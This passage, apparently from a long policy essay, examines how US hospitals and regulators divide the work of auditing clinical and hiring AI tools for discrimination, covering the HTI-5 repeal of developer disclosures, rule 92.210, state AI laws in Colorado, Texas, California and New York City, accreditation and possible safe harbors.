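Even rich hospitals struggle to do this work. *Equity and AI Governance at Academic Medical Centers* (2024) draws on interviews with 17 managers at 13 teaching hospitals between October 2022 and January 2023. The interviewers left questions about inequity until last to see who would raise it unprompted. Managers described bias or equity as a priority at only four of the 13 hospitals. One hospital had only the manager's time, a faculty member's and about half of a statistician's for the work. Several managers worried more about smaller hospitals, which they said install whatever the vendor supplies.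 Their account of small hospitals is second-hand, but it fits the survey.

### What developers had to disclose

A hospital that cannot test a tool can still read about it. In January 2024, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), the part of HHS that certifies electronic health record software, published a rule, HTI-1, intended to make that easier. Nearly all hospitals have certified software because they need it to take part in some Medicare programmes.

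From January 2025, a developer whose certified software came with a predictive tool had to show users 31 facts about it, called source attributes. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a blog post on the later repeal, lists the main ones: who built and funded the tool, its purpose and intended patients, its known risks, its training data, how the developer validated it, how well it performed, and the plan for maintaining it. The developer also had to disclose whether the inputs included race, sex, age and similar characteristics, which paragraph (b) requires a hospital to find out. In a letter to ONC, the California Attorney General (2026) compared the list to a nutrition label and argued that it could reveal possible bias by showing which patients the training data reflected.

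The label covered only tools supplied with certified software, so a start-up selling a separate app did not have to provide one. It also relied on developers to describe their own products accurately.

ONC released a new rule, HTI-5, on 26 October 2026. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), the text of the rule, presents it as a way to cut developers' paperwork and give providers more products to choose from. According to Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, it removed these parts of the AI provisions:

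- the duty to display source attributes, in 45 CFR 170.315(b)(11)(iv) and (v);
- the duty to manage the risks of predictive tools, in (b)(11)(vi);
- the duty to keep the attributes and the risk management up to date, in 170.402(b)(4).

The change takes effect on 28 December 2026, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a report to Congress by its audit office, the GAO. Until then, hospitals can and should save copies of the disclosures for tools they already use. HTI-5 does not prevent developers from continuing to publish them.

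### ONC's reasons for the repeal

ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the labels and that the cost of producing them discouraged investment. It added that the safety of algorithms was a matter for the FDA and the federal nondiscrimination rule.

ONC is probably right about clinicians, since a doctor on a night shift has no time to read about training data. But some public commenters pointed out that the people who needed the labels were the hospital's purchasing and safety staff. Nonalgorithmic reports that a large majority of commenters opposed the removal.

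The savings are also hard to judge. HHS expects HTI-5 to save $108.1 million a year, but that figure covers the whole rule, which drops 14 of the programme's 60 certification criteria. It comes to about $18,000 for each of roughly 6,000 American hospitals, and the labels account for only part of that. If the average hospital now spends more than that part on getting the same answers from its vendors one at a time, the repeal costs more than it saves.

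ONC's last reason, the nondiscrimination rule, is its weakest, because hospitals need the disclosures to comply with that rule. In 2024, OCR told hospitals to consult them when looking for discriminatory tools. FDA review of medical devices cannot replace the disclosures either, because it does not cover many of the tools inside health records. The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) reported critics' warning that HTI-5, then still a proposal, would end the only federal transparency requirement for AI in certified records.

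### Whether less information means a smaller duty

The hospital's duty does shrink in one respect, because a hospital cannot be at fault for failing to read a label that no longer exists. If a developer's own tests show that a model misses more disease in women, and the developer keeps the results private, a hospital that asked, got no answer and had no other warning would have a good defence.

The duty to ask the developer remains, because OCR described it in May 2024, before any developer had to publish a label. The repeal arguably makes asking more important, because the hospital can no longer assume that the answers are available on screen. For products already on the market, asking should take little work, since their developers have already compiled the 31 answers. A developer that builds a new tool in 2027 may never compare its accuracy between groups unless a buyer insists.

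The purchase contract is the natural place for a hospital to set its requirements. Nonalgorithmic recommends making the 31 attributes a condition of purchase and requiring them again with every update. The contract should also give the hospital the right to test the tool and share the results with other customers, since a confidentiality clause could otherwise stop it from warning them.

Contracts work best for buyers whose business the vendor needs. In the 2023 survey, 79% of the hospitals with predictive models got them from the company that supplied their health record system. Replacing that system is a huge project, so a small hospital cannot credibly threaten to leave over a missing disclosure.

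Medicare's pilot of AI for prior authorisation shows what a powerful buyer can find out. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued and obtained records showing that Medicare sent compliance demands to four of its six AI vendors in the first three months, over problems that included late decisions and apparently wrong denials. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and the figure rose to 84% after clinician review. Nonalgorithmic describes these records as valuable because they show how often human review changed the answer. A system designed to pass doubtful cases to a person would produce similar results even if it worked well, so the figures don't measure how often the AI was wrong. The method is still useful because a clinic with no access to a model's workings can count how often its staff overrule the model, and for which patients.

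If a vendor refuses to answer, the clinic should keep the refusal on file, enter the same patient twice, changing only the recorded race, and look for a competing product. These steps take a few hours, and the clinic can then prove it made an effort, even if it learned little about the tool.

### The patients whom the duty may protect least

Mello and Roberts (2024), in *Antidiscrimination Law Meets Artificial Intelligence*, questioned whether it is fair to make users of AI legally responsible for managing its risk of discrimination. A hospital is legally responsible for the result even though it did not choose the training data and usually cannot inspect the model.

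Hospitals and clinics that serve many poor and minority patients often have the least money to spend on checking software. If OCR demands the same audit of everyone, these providers must pay for it with money they would otherwise spend on care. OCR's size-and-resources factor allows it to demand less of them, but then their patients get less protection. Mello and Roberts called it "dispiriting" that the rule might have its weakest effect in the places most important to vulnerable patients.

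The survey evidence supports their premise about resources, but it does not show that decision tools do more harm at poorer hospitals, which use fewer predictive models. But each model they do use may be riskier. A developer that trained its model on patients at large teaching hospitals has the least reason to expect it to work at a rural hospital, which is also the least likely to find out whether it does.

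A lighter audit duty would be fairer to a struggling clinic but would leave its patients less protected. To address both complaints, unfairness to hospitals and weak protection for patients, someone else has to do the audit or pay for it.

### Why users should still be responsible

One argument for making users responsible is that only they know how they plan to use a tool. One of the teaching hospitals in the interview study had a model that predicted which patients would miss appointments. The staff saw no problem with its inputs, but became concerned when they considered whom it would flag, including people who use wheelchairs or have no transport. If the hospital double-booked those patients' slots and they turned up, the people who found it hardest to come would face the worst delays. (As a scheduling tool, the model might fall outside 92.210, but the same problem can arise with a clinical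 score.) The developer could not have discovered this by testing the model, because the harm would come from how the hospital planned to use it.

Hospitals also choose thresholds, train staff and hold the records of what later happened to patients. The cost-predicting model forecast costs accurately, and the harm came from health systems using those forecasts to decide who needed nursing. If the developer alone were responsible, it could reasonably reply that customers had used its product for the wrong purpose.

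The limits of OCR's powers also support holding hospitals responsible. Section 1557 applies to organisations that take federal money, so it does not cover many software companies. If OCR excused hospitals because the developer was at fault, patients would often have nobody to hold responsible under the statute. Holding hospitals responsible also gives them a reason to prefer vendors that disclose information about their tools, although this incentive is weak where a single company supplies most of a hospital's software.

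Guido Calabresi, a founder of the economic study of law, argued in 1970 that the cost of accidents should fall on whoever can avoid them most cheaply. For decision tools, that party differs from stage to stage. The developer can list the inputs and compare accuracy between groups once for all its customers, whereas the hospital is better placed to check its own threshold and how its doctors use the score. HTI-1 and 92.210 together divided the work in nearly this way. HHS has since repealed the developer's half, leaving hospitals responsible for facts that developers can supply far more cheaply. *Addressing AI Algorithmic Bias in Health Care* (2024), a commentary in JAMA, likewise recommended that health facilities, developers and regulators share the responsibility.

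### Who should do the work

The proposed remedies all shift some of the work or the legal risk from one party to another, but the medical risk stays with the patient, who suffers the missed diagnosis no matter who was supposed to prevent it.

| Remedy | Who does the checking | Who bears the legal risk if nobody checks |
|---|---|---|
| Duties on developers | The developer, once per product | The developer, with the hospital still liable for its own use |
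| Shared audits | A body acting for many providers | Each provider separately |
| Contract terms | The developer, for buyers that insist | The hospital, which may recover money from the developer |
| Technical assistance | The provider, with expert help | The provider |
| A lighter duty for small providers | The provider, but less thoroughly | Nobody, for the checks the law no longer requires |

**Duties on developers.** A developer can spread the cost of testing across its customers through its price. If a $60,000 audit covers a product with 500 customers, each pays $120, and small clinics benefit from the same test as large hospitals. Developers object that mandatory testing and disclosure discourage investment, which was one of ONC's reasons for the repeal. They also have an interest in passing their own products, so buyers need enough detail to check the work. A duty on developers is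 still the best way to get inputs and training data audited, because no one else has them. HTI-5 has made such a federal duty unlikely for now.

**Shared audits.** The kidney task force was in effect a shared audit. If each of its 40 sessions lasted an hour and all 14 members attended, they spent a total of 560 hours in meetings, or less than six minutes per American hospital. In the earlier example of a hundred clinics, a joint audit costs each clinic $600, well below the $2,500 of harm each could expect.

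Sharing also gives auditors enough patients to measure error rates in small groups, which a single clinic could not do however much it spent. Suppose 5% of a clinic's 1,000 patients have a particular disability and one in ten of those has the disease. The clinic then has only five such patients, too few to measure how often a tool misses the disease in that group. A hundred such clinics together have 500, more than the 290 or so that an auditor needs to tell a miss rate of 20% from one of 30%.

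A pooled result is an average, however, so a tool could pass even if it works well at 95 clinics and badly at the other five. Each clinic therefore still has to look at its own use. The clinics would also have to agree on definitions and protect patients' records. If a clinic can read the results for free, it has a reason to let the others pay. A membership organisation, such as a hospital association or a purchasing group, could avoid this by paying for audits out of the fees it already collects. Each clinic would remain answerable to OCR, so it should get a copy of the audit report and confirm that the report covers the version of the tool the clinic uses.

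A developer can agree by contract to cover the hospital's losses from a discriminatory tool, but OCR can still find the hospital in violation, and the hospital can recover only what the developer is able to pay. Small providers could bargain jointly for standard terms, and a large health system could help them by publishing the terms it has negotiated.

**Technical assistance.** La Cava and colleagues want the agency that runs Medicare, or a similar body, to assemble experts from several fields to write a standard guide, with the scope and frequency of audits matched to each organisation's capacity. They also argue that every provider needs affordable expert help. Olsen (2026), in *HHS details takeaways from sweeping AI request for information*, reported that the health sector had asked HHS for support with governing AI and help in evaluating tools. OCR gave states this kind of help when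 they rewrote their pandemic triage plans. But without staff to apply it, a guide would do little for a clinic with six doctors, and an agency can withdraw its help as easily as ONC withdrew the labels. A provider still owes the duty if promised help never arrives, so OCR should consider the missing help when it judges what was reasonable.

**A lighter duty for small providers** is the only remedy already in place, through OCR's size-and-resources factor. Used alone, it produces the result that Mello and Roberts feared. OCR could limit the damage by letting small providers do less of the testing themselves while still requiring them to check whether someone has done it. A clinic could rely on a shared audit, a developer's published results or a larger hospital's findings on similar patients, and would have to keep a copy.

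If no such evidence exists for a tool that decides who gets treatment, a small clinic should normally not be among its first users, unless going without the tool would be worse. For example, an untested sepsis alert may save lives at a rural hospital with no specialist on call at night. Such a hospital can reasonably use the alert, provided that staff don't assume a patient is safe because no alert appeared, and someone reviews the records of patients whose sepsis it missed.

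## Ways to make the standard definite: presumptions, safe harbors and checklists

A clinic that relies on an audit it shares with other clinics cannot yet know whether OCR will accept that as a reasonable effort. Lawmakers can settle such questions in advance in several ways. If an organisation takes certain steps, they can presume it was careful or give it a safe harbor, which protects it from liability altogether. They can also let it use its own tests as evidence, order everyone to do the same audit, or leave the details to a private accreditor. Otherwise a regulator has to work out the answer case by case. American authorities have tried all of these, with mostly discouraging results.

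The state AI laws apply more clearly to hiring than to patient care, so this section compares them using another hypothetical tool, software that scores applications for nursing jobs at a hospital. The software advances 30 of every 100 male applicants to an interview, but only 21 of every 100 female applicants.

### Colorado's presumption of reasonable care

Colorado's 2024 AI Act contained the state duty most like the one in 92.210. It covered "high-risk" AI systems, meaning those that played a substantial part in decisions about matters such as jobs, loans or health care. Organisations that developed or used them had to take reasonable care to protect people from known or reasonably foreseeable discrimination, including unlawful effects nobody intended.

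The Act gave "reasonable care" some content through a rebuttable presumption, a conclusion that stands unless the other side disproves it. If the state's attorney general sued, the court would presume that an organisation using a system had been careful if it had taken a list of steps. The official summary, the Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), includes these:

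- run a risk management programme;
- complete an impact assessment;
- check every year that the system is not discriminating;
- tell people when the system plays a substantial part in a decision about them;
- let them correct wrong data;
- let them appeal against an adverse decision, to a human where feasible;
- publish a statement about the systems in use and their risks;
- report any discrimination it discovers to the attorney general within 90 days.

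If the attorney general had sued the hospital over its nursing software, the hospital would have produced its records of these steps. The attorney general could still have won by proving that the annual check revealed the gap between men and women and that managers ignored it. The presumption was also less generous than it looks, because a hospital earned it only by obeying the rest of the Act, which it had to do anyway.

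The Act also offered a defence to an organisation that found a violation through user feedback, adversarial testing or internal review, and fixed it. The organisation had to prove this and show that it otherwise followed a recognised framework for managing AI risk. One option was to follow the latest framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for technical standards, together with an international standard. In its presentation *Algorithmic Discrimination* (2024), the civil liberties group ACLU of Colorado listed both the defence and the presumption among the Act's weaknesses and called for the law to specify how to validate a tool. That criticism is fair, because a hospital could complete an impact assessment that covered the wrong questions and still have a document to show a judge.

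The presumption was never tested, because the Act never took effect. Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, signed it with reservations, and the legislature postponed its start from February to June 2026. In April 2026 the AI company xAI sued to block it, arguing among other things that "reasonable care" was unconstitutionally vague, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026). The Justice Department joined the case on a different ground, arguing that making companies prevent unintended disparities forces them to discriminate on purpose. Polis signed a replacement law on 14 May, apparently before any ruling on either argument.

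The vagueness argument was weak against "reasonable care", which courts have applied in negligence cases for well over a century. The Act also said more than 92.210 does about what would count. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*, a law firm's account of the repeal, describes the new law as removing both "vague standards" and governance requirements. Businesses disliked the listed steps as well as the open-ended duty, so a more precise list would probably not have saved the Act.

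The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), applies to decisions from 1 January 2027. Organisations must tell people when they use automated technology in important decisions, explain adverse outcomes within 30 days, keep records for three years and offer human review where commercially reasonable. The law imposes no duty of reasonable care and requires no impact assessments, and compliance is no defence to a discrimination claim. Ropes & Gray's *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care* (2026) notes that health providers and insurers are largely exempt except when they act as employers. A Colorado hospital will therefore have to explain a rejection by its nurse-hiring software, but it owes patients scored for heart failure only a general notice that it uses advanced technology.

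One section of the new law could still affect hospitals that buy clinical tools, because the health exemption does not list it. Under that section, courts must divide fault for unlawful discrimination under state law between the developer and the user, and a contract cannot make one of them pay for the other's own discrimination. A Colorado hospital should therefore not count on a vendor's promise to cover losses from the hospital's own discrimination.

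Colorado is also planning a presumption that works against the organisation. The new law applies only if a tool "materially influences" a decision. The attorney general's draft rules of October 2026 would presume that a tool did so if its output concerned the person, the decision-maker reviewed the output, and the decision matched it. The organisation could rebut this with evidence that the decision-maker independently reviewed substantial information. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) objected that this confuses correlation with causation, because the presumption also covers a recruiter who independently agrees with the software. That is true, but the recruiter knows why she rejected the applicant, and a short note of her reasons at the time would usually be enough to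 rebut the presumption, whereas the applicant has no way to prove what influenced her.

### The Texas safe harbor

Texas first considered a law much like Colorado's. According to the *Texas Responsible AI Governance Act* entry in AGORA, a database of AI legislation, a December 2024 draft included duties to prevent algorithmic discrimination and to assess high-risk systems. The version that took effect in January 2026, the Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149*, prohibits only developing or using AI "with the intent to unlawfully discriminate". A disparate impact alone is not enough to prove that intent.

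The law presumes that everyone "used reasonable care as required under this chapter", without requiring them to do anything first, but the chapter contains no duty of reasonable care. The phrase is probably left over from the earlier draft.

The safe harbor protects a defendant who discovers a violation through feedback from a developer or user, through testing, or by following a state agency's guidelines. It also covers violations found through an internal review, but only if the defendant substantially complies with the latest version of NIST's profile for generative AI or another recognised framework. An organisation that discovers a violation by testing its tools therefore doesn't need to comply with a framework to be protected.

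Colorado's defense required an organization to find the violation and cure it. The Texas safe harbor mentions only finding it, so on a literal reading a company could discover deliberate discrimination through its own tests, leave it in place and escape liability. A court might well reject that reading. A different section gives anyone the attorney general accuses 60 days to cure the violation before a lawsuit, and sets penalties of up to $200,000 for a violation that cannot be cured.

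The safe harbor can do little for the nursing software, because the hospital never meant to exclude women and so has not broken this law. It might help a company whose engineer had secretly and deliberately built in a proxy. Most organisations are not violating the prohibition, so they have no reason to seek protection from it. The law's effect on behaviour is hard to measure, because it is less than a year old and there is no public record of who follows a framework. Judging by its wording, the law is unlikely to lead to many audits.

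The framework also would not settle how well a tool must perform. NIST's profile suggests about 200 actions for managing the risks of generative AI, including testing for bias, but sets no limit on how far a tool's error rates may differ between groups. A hospital could follow it conscientiously and still not know whether a gap of ten percentage points is acceptable.

### Testing as evidence in California

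California's rules on automated decisions in employment took effect on 1 October 2025. They apply the state's existing discrimination law to software, as the California Civil Rights Council's *Civil Rights Council Secures Approval for Regulations to Protect Against Employment Discrimination* (2025) explains. That law covers disparate impact as well as direct discrimination, according to Mayer Brown's *California Adopts New Employment AI Regulations Effective October 1, 2025* (2025). A woman the nursing software rejected could therefore have a claim even though the hospital did not mean to discriminate.

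California's AI employment regulations make anti-bias testing relevant evidence, both for a discrimination claim and for any defence to it. They do not quite require testing, although *California Approves Landmark AI Employment Regulations*, by Waddell, Rosenquist and colleagues, describes them as doing so. A court can consider the "quality, efficacy, recency, and scope" of the employer's efforts, what the tests found and how the employer responded. It can also consider the lack of any testing.

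The last point removes the advantage that federal law gives a hospital that never measures its outcomes, because in California the lack of measurement weakens its defence. The emphasis on the employer's response also means that the hospital cannot commission a test, learn that women pass at a lower rate and do nothing about it.

The weakness is that nobody knows in advance how much weight a given test will carry. An employer that tested last year's version of the software 18 months ago has some evidence in its favour but cannot tell whether it is enough. The visible effect so far is on legal advice. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg told California employers to document bias testing, keep records and maintain human oversight. Such advice often changes what large employers do, but there is no good count yet of how many have started testing.

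### New York City's compulsory audit

New York City left much less to judgment. Since July 2023, an employer that uses an automated tool to hire or promote people has needed an independent audit of the tool every year. It must publish the results and tell applicants about the tool. The auditor calculates the share of each sex and racial group that the tool selects, then divides it by the share for the group selected at the highest rate. For the nursing software, the result for women is 21 ÷ 30, or 0.70. AI Audits USA's *Local Law 144 statistics* notes that auditors flag ratios below 0.80, a rule-of-thumb threshold in employment law. But the city does not require employers to improve a low ratio.

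The calculation omits age and disability, and it cannot show whether the tool rejected good nurses or weak ones. But two auditors with the same data should get the same answer.

Few employers published an audit. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators looked for the required documents from 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices, or about 5% and 3%. The city's law covers a tool only if it largely replaces human discretion, and each employer judges for itself whether its tool does. An outsider who finds no audit therefore cannot tell whether the employer broke the law or was not covered by it. Nearly all the published audits reported impact ratios above 0.8, which may mean that employers with worse results decided the law did not apply to them.

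Applicants could not make up for this, because they could not realistically be expected to find or use the notices and audits, as Consumer Reports' *New Research* found. The city's enforcement was also poor. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* recounts that the state comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The comptroller called it "ineffective", partly because of how the city handled complaints, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). AI Audits USA reports that the city had found one problem among 32 companies, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible ones.

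The city's precise rule achieved little because the city did not know who had to follow it and seldom checked whether they did. The transplant network's order was just as precise, but it worked much better because the network knew every hospital it covered and made each one sign a statement.

The laws also treat the hospital differently depending on what it does about a gap. The table assumes that the software falls within each law and that the hospital does not intend to exclude women.

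| | Tests and fixes the gap | Tests and does nothing | Never tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado's 2024 Act (never in force) | Presumption of care, if it took the other steps | Attorney general could use the results to rebut the presumption | No presumption, and a breach of the annual check |
| Texas | No violation | No violation | No violation |
| California | Testing and repair help its defence | Results and inaction count against it | Lack of testing can count against it |
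| New York City | Complies if it publishes the audit and notices | Complies if it publishes the audit and notices | Violation |

Of these provisions, only Colorado's and California's gave the hospital a legal reason to fix the problems it found, though an applicant in New York could still bring an ordinary discrimination claim. A regulator that wants audits to improve care should care most about the middle column.

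### Private accreditation

The Joint Commission, a private body whose standards cover many questions of safety, accredits most American hospitals, and Medicare accepts its accreditation as proof that a hospital meets federal conditions for payment. In September 2025, the Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems, technology companies and other organisations, published guidance on the responsible use of AI.

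The guidance has seven elements: governance, privacy and transparency, data security, ongoing quality monitoring, confidential reporting of safety events, risk and bias assessment, and staff training. It encourages hospitals to ask whether a developer tested a tool on patients like theirs, and to keep checking it after installation. The two bodies promised to follow the guidance with playbooks and a voluntary certification.

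The Joint Commission's guidance is the only option here that professionals designed for clinical AI, and hospitals know how to prepare for the Commission's inspections. The guidance is voluntary, and following it does not protect a hospital from OCR, but it could still affect what the law requires. In *Darling*, the court accepted accreditation standards as evidence of what a careful hospital does, and an investigator could use the AI guidance similarly. A hospital that had never assessed a tool for bias would then struggle to argue that nobody had recommended doing so.

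The general record of accreditation gives reason not to expect too much from it. In 2018, Miranda Lam and colleagues compared patients at about 4,400 American hospitals. Among patients with common medical conditions, 10.2% died within 30 days at accredited hospitals and 10.6% at hospitals that state inspectors reviewed instead. For surgical patients there was practically no difference. The comparison gives little support to the idea that private accreditors do better than state inspectors, though it cannot show what would happen if nobody inspected hospitals.

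An accreditor also depends on fees from the organisations it inspects, and a coalition that includes technology companies has an interest in standards its members can meet. California has tried to address part of this problem by regulating auditors. In September 2026 it enacted two laws, one setting criteria for independent organisations that verify AI systems and the other creating a state registry of auditors, as StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reported. From 2029, only registered auditors may carry out AI audits needed for compliance with state law, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). The Business Software Alliance, an industry group, objected that California was creating its own regime before national and international standards had settled. A registry can exclude unqualified auditors,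 but it does not define what an audit should measure.

### Case-by-case enforcement in data security

Data security has the longest record of regulators defining vague duties through individual cases. Since the early 2000s, the FTC has brought dozens of cases against companies with poor security, and nearly all of the cases settled. In 2014 the law professors Daniel Solove and Woodrow Hartzog argued that lawyers had come to read these settlements much as they read judges' decisions. A company could learn from the settlements that it should not store passwords in plain text or leave default settings unchanged. The method is slow, and companies learn mainly about mistakes that somebody has already made.

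An employee at LabMD, a small medical laboratory in Atlanta, installed a music-sharing program on a work computer, which exposed a file with personal information on about 9,300 patients. LabMD refused to settle with the FTC, which ordered it to set up a security programme "reasonably designed" to protect such information. A federal appeals court threw out the order in *LabMD v. FTC* (2018).

The court illustrated the problem with a hypothetical dispute in which the FTC later accuses LabMD of violating the order by not adopting a particular safeguard. The FTC's expert testifies that a reasonable programme would include it, and LabMD's expert disagrees. Nothing in the order resolves the disagreement, so a judge would have to invent the requirement while deciding whether to punish the company for not meeting it.

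The decision leaves 92.210 enforceable. The judges assumed for the sake of argument that LabMD's careless security had broken the law, and objected only to an order that repeated the vague standard. OCR could therefore find that a hospital made too little effort, but an order telling it to "make reasonable efforts" in future could face the same objection. OCR would do better to order the hospital to list its tools by a set date and compare missed diagnoses by disability.

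In response, the FTC began in 2019 to name particular safeguards in its orders, such as staff training, access controls and encryption, and to require a senior manager to certify compliance each year. These orders gave later companies clearer instructions, but LabMD got little from its victory because it had already stopped most of its business by then.

OCR already enforces a flexible duty under the security rule of HIPAA, the federal health privacy law. The rule requires "reasonable and appropriate" protection for electronic records, and organisations must consider their size, their capabilities, the cost, and the probability and seriousness of the risk. The rule's detailed measures are either "required", which an organisation must adopt, or "addressable". It must adopt an addressable measure, such as encryption, if that is reasonable. If not, it must write down why and use an equivalent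 measure where one is reasonable.

Many organisations did not make this approach work, though it seems a very good compromise between flexibility and precision. The rule's most basic requirement is a thorough analysis of the risks to patients' records. When OCR audited 166 health providers, insurers and similar organisations in 2016 and 2017, more than a decade after the rule took effect, only 14% had substantially met it. In January 2025 HHS proposed to abolish most of the distinction between required and addressable measures, because too many organisations were treating "addressable" as optional.

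OCR also lost an important case in 2021, when a federal appeals court cancelled its $4.3 million fine against the M.D. Anderson Cancer Center in Texas. The fine followed the loss of a laptop and two memory sticks holding unencrypted data on almost 35,000 people. The court reasoned that the rule required a mechanism for encrypting data and that the hospital had one, even though some staff had not used it. The judges also criticised OCR for punishing M.D. Anderson without explaining why it had treated similar organisations more leniently.

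That criticism bears on 92.210. A regulator that decides case by case has to treat like cases alike, and nobody can check that it does unless it publishes its decisions. OCR has published none under paragraphs (b) and (c), and if there are no cases, enforcement cannot clarify what the duty requires.

### Whether to write rules or keep the standard

The case for replacing an open standard with detailed rules rests mostly on cost:

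1. Under a standard, each hospital must work out for itself what is enough, often with a lawyer's help.
2. Many hospitals use the same tools and face the same questions about them.
3. An agency that answers a question once spares all of them the work.
4. Rules are therefore cheaper than standards when many hospitals are in the same position.

The economist and lawyer Louis Kaplow developed this reasoning in 1992. Suppose deciding how to check a tool costs each hospital $3,000 under a standard and $500 under a rule, and HHS spends $2 million to research and write the rule. The rule saves each hospital $2,500, so it recovers its cost once 800 hospitals use the tool. If 5,000 hospitals use the tool, the rule saves them $12.5 million, about six times its cost. If only 200 use it, the rule saves them $500,000, so HHS should keep the standard for that tool.

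Certainty does more than save lawyers' fees. A hospital that cannot tell how much auditing is enough may audit a harmless tool far too much, stop using a helpful one, or decide that the effort is hopeless and do nothing. The poor HIPAA audit results fit the last response, although organisations may simply have expected not to get caught.

But people can evade a precise rule more easily than a general standard. New York employers could avoid an audit by deciding that the city's rule didn't cover their tool. Under paragraph (b) of 92.210, a vendor can already take its product outside the duty in a similar way, by removing the age field.

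Rules also encourage box-ticking when they require documents. A hospital that must complete an impact assessment may satisfy the rule with a consultant's template, without anyone looking at a patient's record. The network's order to correct kidney waiting times instead required a result, which a programme director could hardly produce without doing the work.

The third problem is that specific rules go out of date. New York's calculation works for software that produces a score or a yes-or-no answer. If the hospital uses a language model that writes the recruiter a paragraph about each nurse, the auditor can't calculate a selection rate until somebody decides how to turn the paragraphs into outcomes. HHS would have to amend its rules every time developers changed what tools produce, and the 2024 regulation took nearly two years to go from draft to final text.

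Kaplow's reasoning and these objections apply to different parts of an audit. Listing a tool's inputs and recording its version involve the same work for a kidney equation as for a language model, so a rule for these steps would save a lot of money and rarely need updating. Which errors to compare depends on the tool and the decision, so a fixed rule would often get it wrong. A rule for the simple steps can give tiny clinics longer deadlines, which addresses their need for some leniency, the strongest argument for leaving even those steps to a standard.

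### An official guide with legal protection

Before OCR finished the regulation, health law scholars Carmel Shachar and Sara Gerke proposed a safe harbor for clinicians. A clinician who could prove that she had followed specified recommendations, such as the American Medical Association's framework for trustworthy AI, would not be liable under 92.210. They worried that without this protection, smaller providers would have to choose between legal risk and giving up useful tools. TechTarget's *More Guidance Needed to Curb Discrimination by Clinical Algorithm Use* summarises their article.

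The worry was reasonable, but the AMA's framework would make a poor test because it consists largely of general principles. A clinician could sincerely agree with all of them without checking any tools. Protection should depend on steps whose results an investigator can inspect.

La Cava and colleagues propose a better version of the idea, an official guide that would give legal protection as well as instructions. A hospital that followed it would know it had complied. The guide could build on work by industry and academic coalitions. It would give a clinic with six doctors a list of tasks, so the clinic wouldn't have to work out for itself what counts as reasonable efforts, which it has no way to do.

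They are less sure about OCR announcing a safe harbor by itself, because courts now defer less to agencies. That doubt is sound for the meaning of the statute but weaker for the phrase "reasonable efforts", which comes from OCR's own regulation. In *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019), the Supreme Court kept a limited form of deference to an agency's reading of its own ambiguous rules. Since OCR is also the body most likely to bring a case, its promise not to pursue hospitals that follow the guide would give them substantial protection in practice, though a later director could withdraw it. Lasting protection would require amending the regulation after public comment.

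The most serious objection is that a safe harbor freezes the standard while tools change. If HHS had published a guide in 2012, it would almost certainly have recommended the 2009 equation for kidney function, including its race term, because that was the best advice then available. A hospital could then have kept the race term for years without legal risk while the evidence against it accumulated. Beth Israel Deaconess would have lost the safe harbor's protection when it dropped the term in 2017.

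Supporters can reply that hospitals are making little progress without a guide, since fewer than a third of those in the 2023 survey had tested any model for bias on their own patients. Even a guide that froze practice at a decent level would be an improvement for most patients, and the hospitals most likely to move beyond it are large ones with their own experts. This argument is persuasive for the average hospital, but it does not address the kidney example, in which the guide would have recommended the harmful tool.

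Tying protection to the latest version of a framework, as Texas does, keeps the standard current but gives control of it to whoever writes the framework. In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan called for NIST to remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion from its main AI framework. If NIST does so, a state that relies on the latest version will adopt the change without a vote. An official federal guide would have the same weakness. The present OCR is wary of racial statistics, so its guide might leave out the comparison that would have exposed the cost-predicting model.

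A rebuttable presumption would avoid most of the freezing. A hospital that followed the guide would be presumed to have made reasonable efforts, but OCR could rebut the presumption with evidence that the hospital had received a specific warning and done nothing. The warning might be a complaint, a notice from the developer, a safety communication from the FDA or the hospital's own test results. The hospital that kept the race term would have lost its protection by the time the kidney task force reported. Limiting rebuttal to specific warnings matters because the guide would provide no certainty if OCR could rebut the presumption merely by arguing that the hospital should have done more.

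The guide should also let a hospital depart from it for a recorded clinical reason without losing the presumption. That exception would have protected Beth Israel Deaconess. Each part of the guide should expire after perhaps three years unless HHS renews it, so that hospitals know when their protection ends and HHS has to review the evidence again to keep the guide in force.

Congress has already given OCR a milder version of this approach. Under a 2021 amendment to the health privacy law, OCR must consider whether an organisation had recognised security practices in place for the previous 12 months, and can reduce a fine or end an audit early if it did, though the organisation is still liable. Congress could extend the same treatment to audits of decision tools. A clinic that had kept a current copy of a shared audit and acted on its warnings could then expect a smaller penalty if the tool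 still discriminated.
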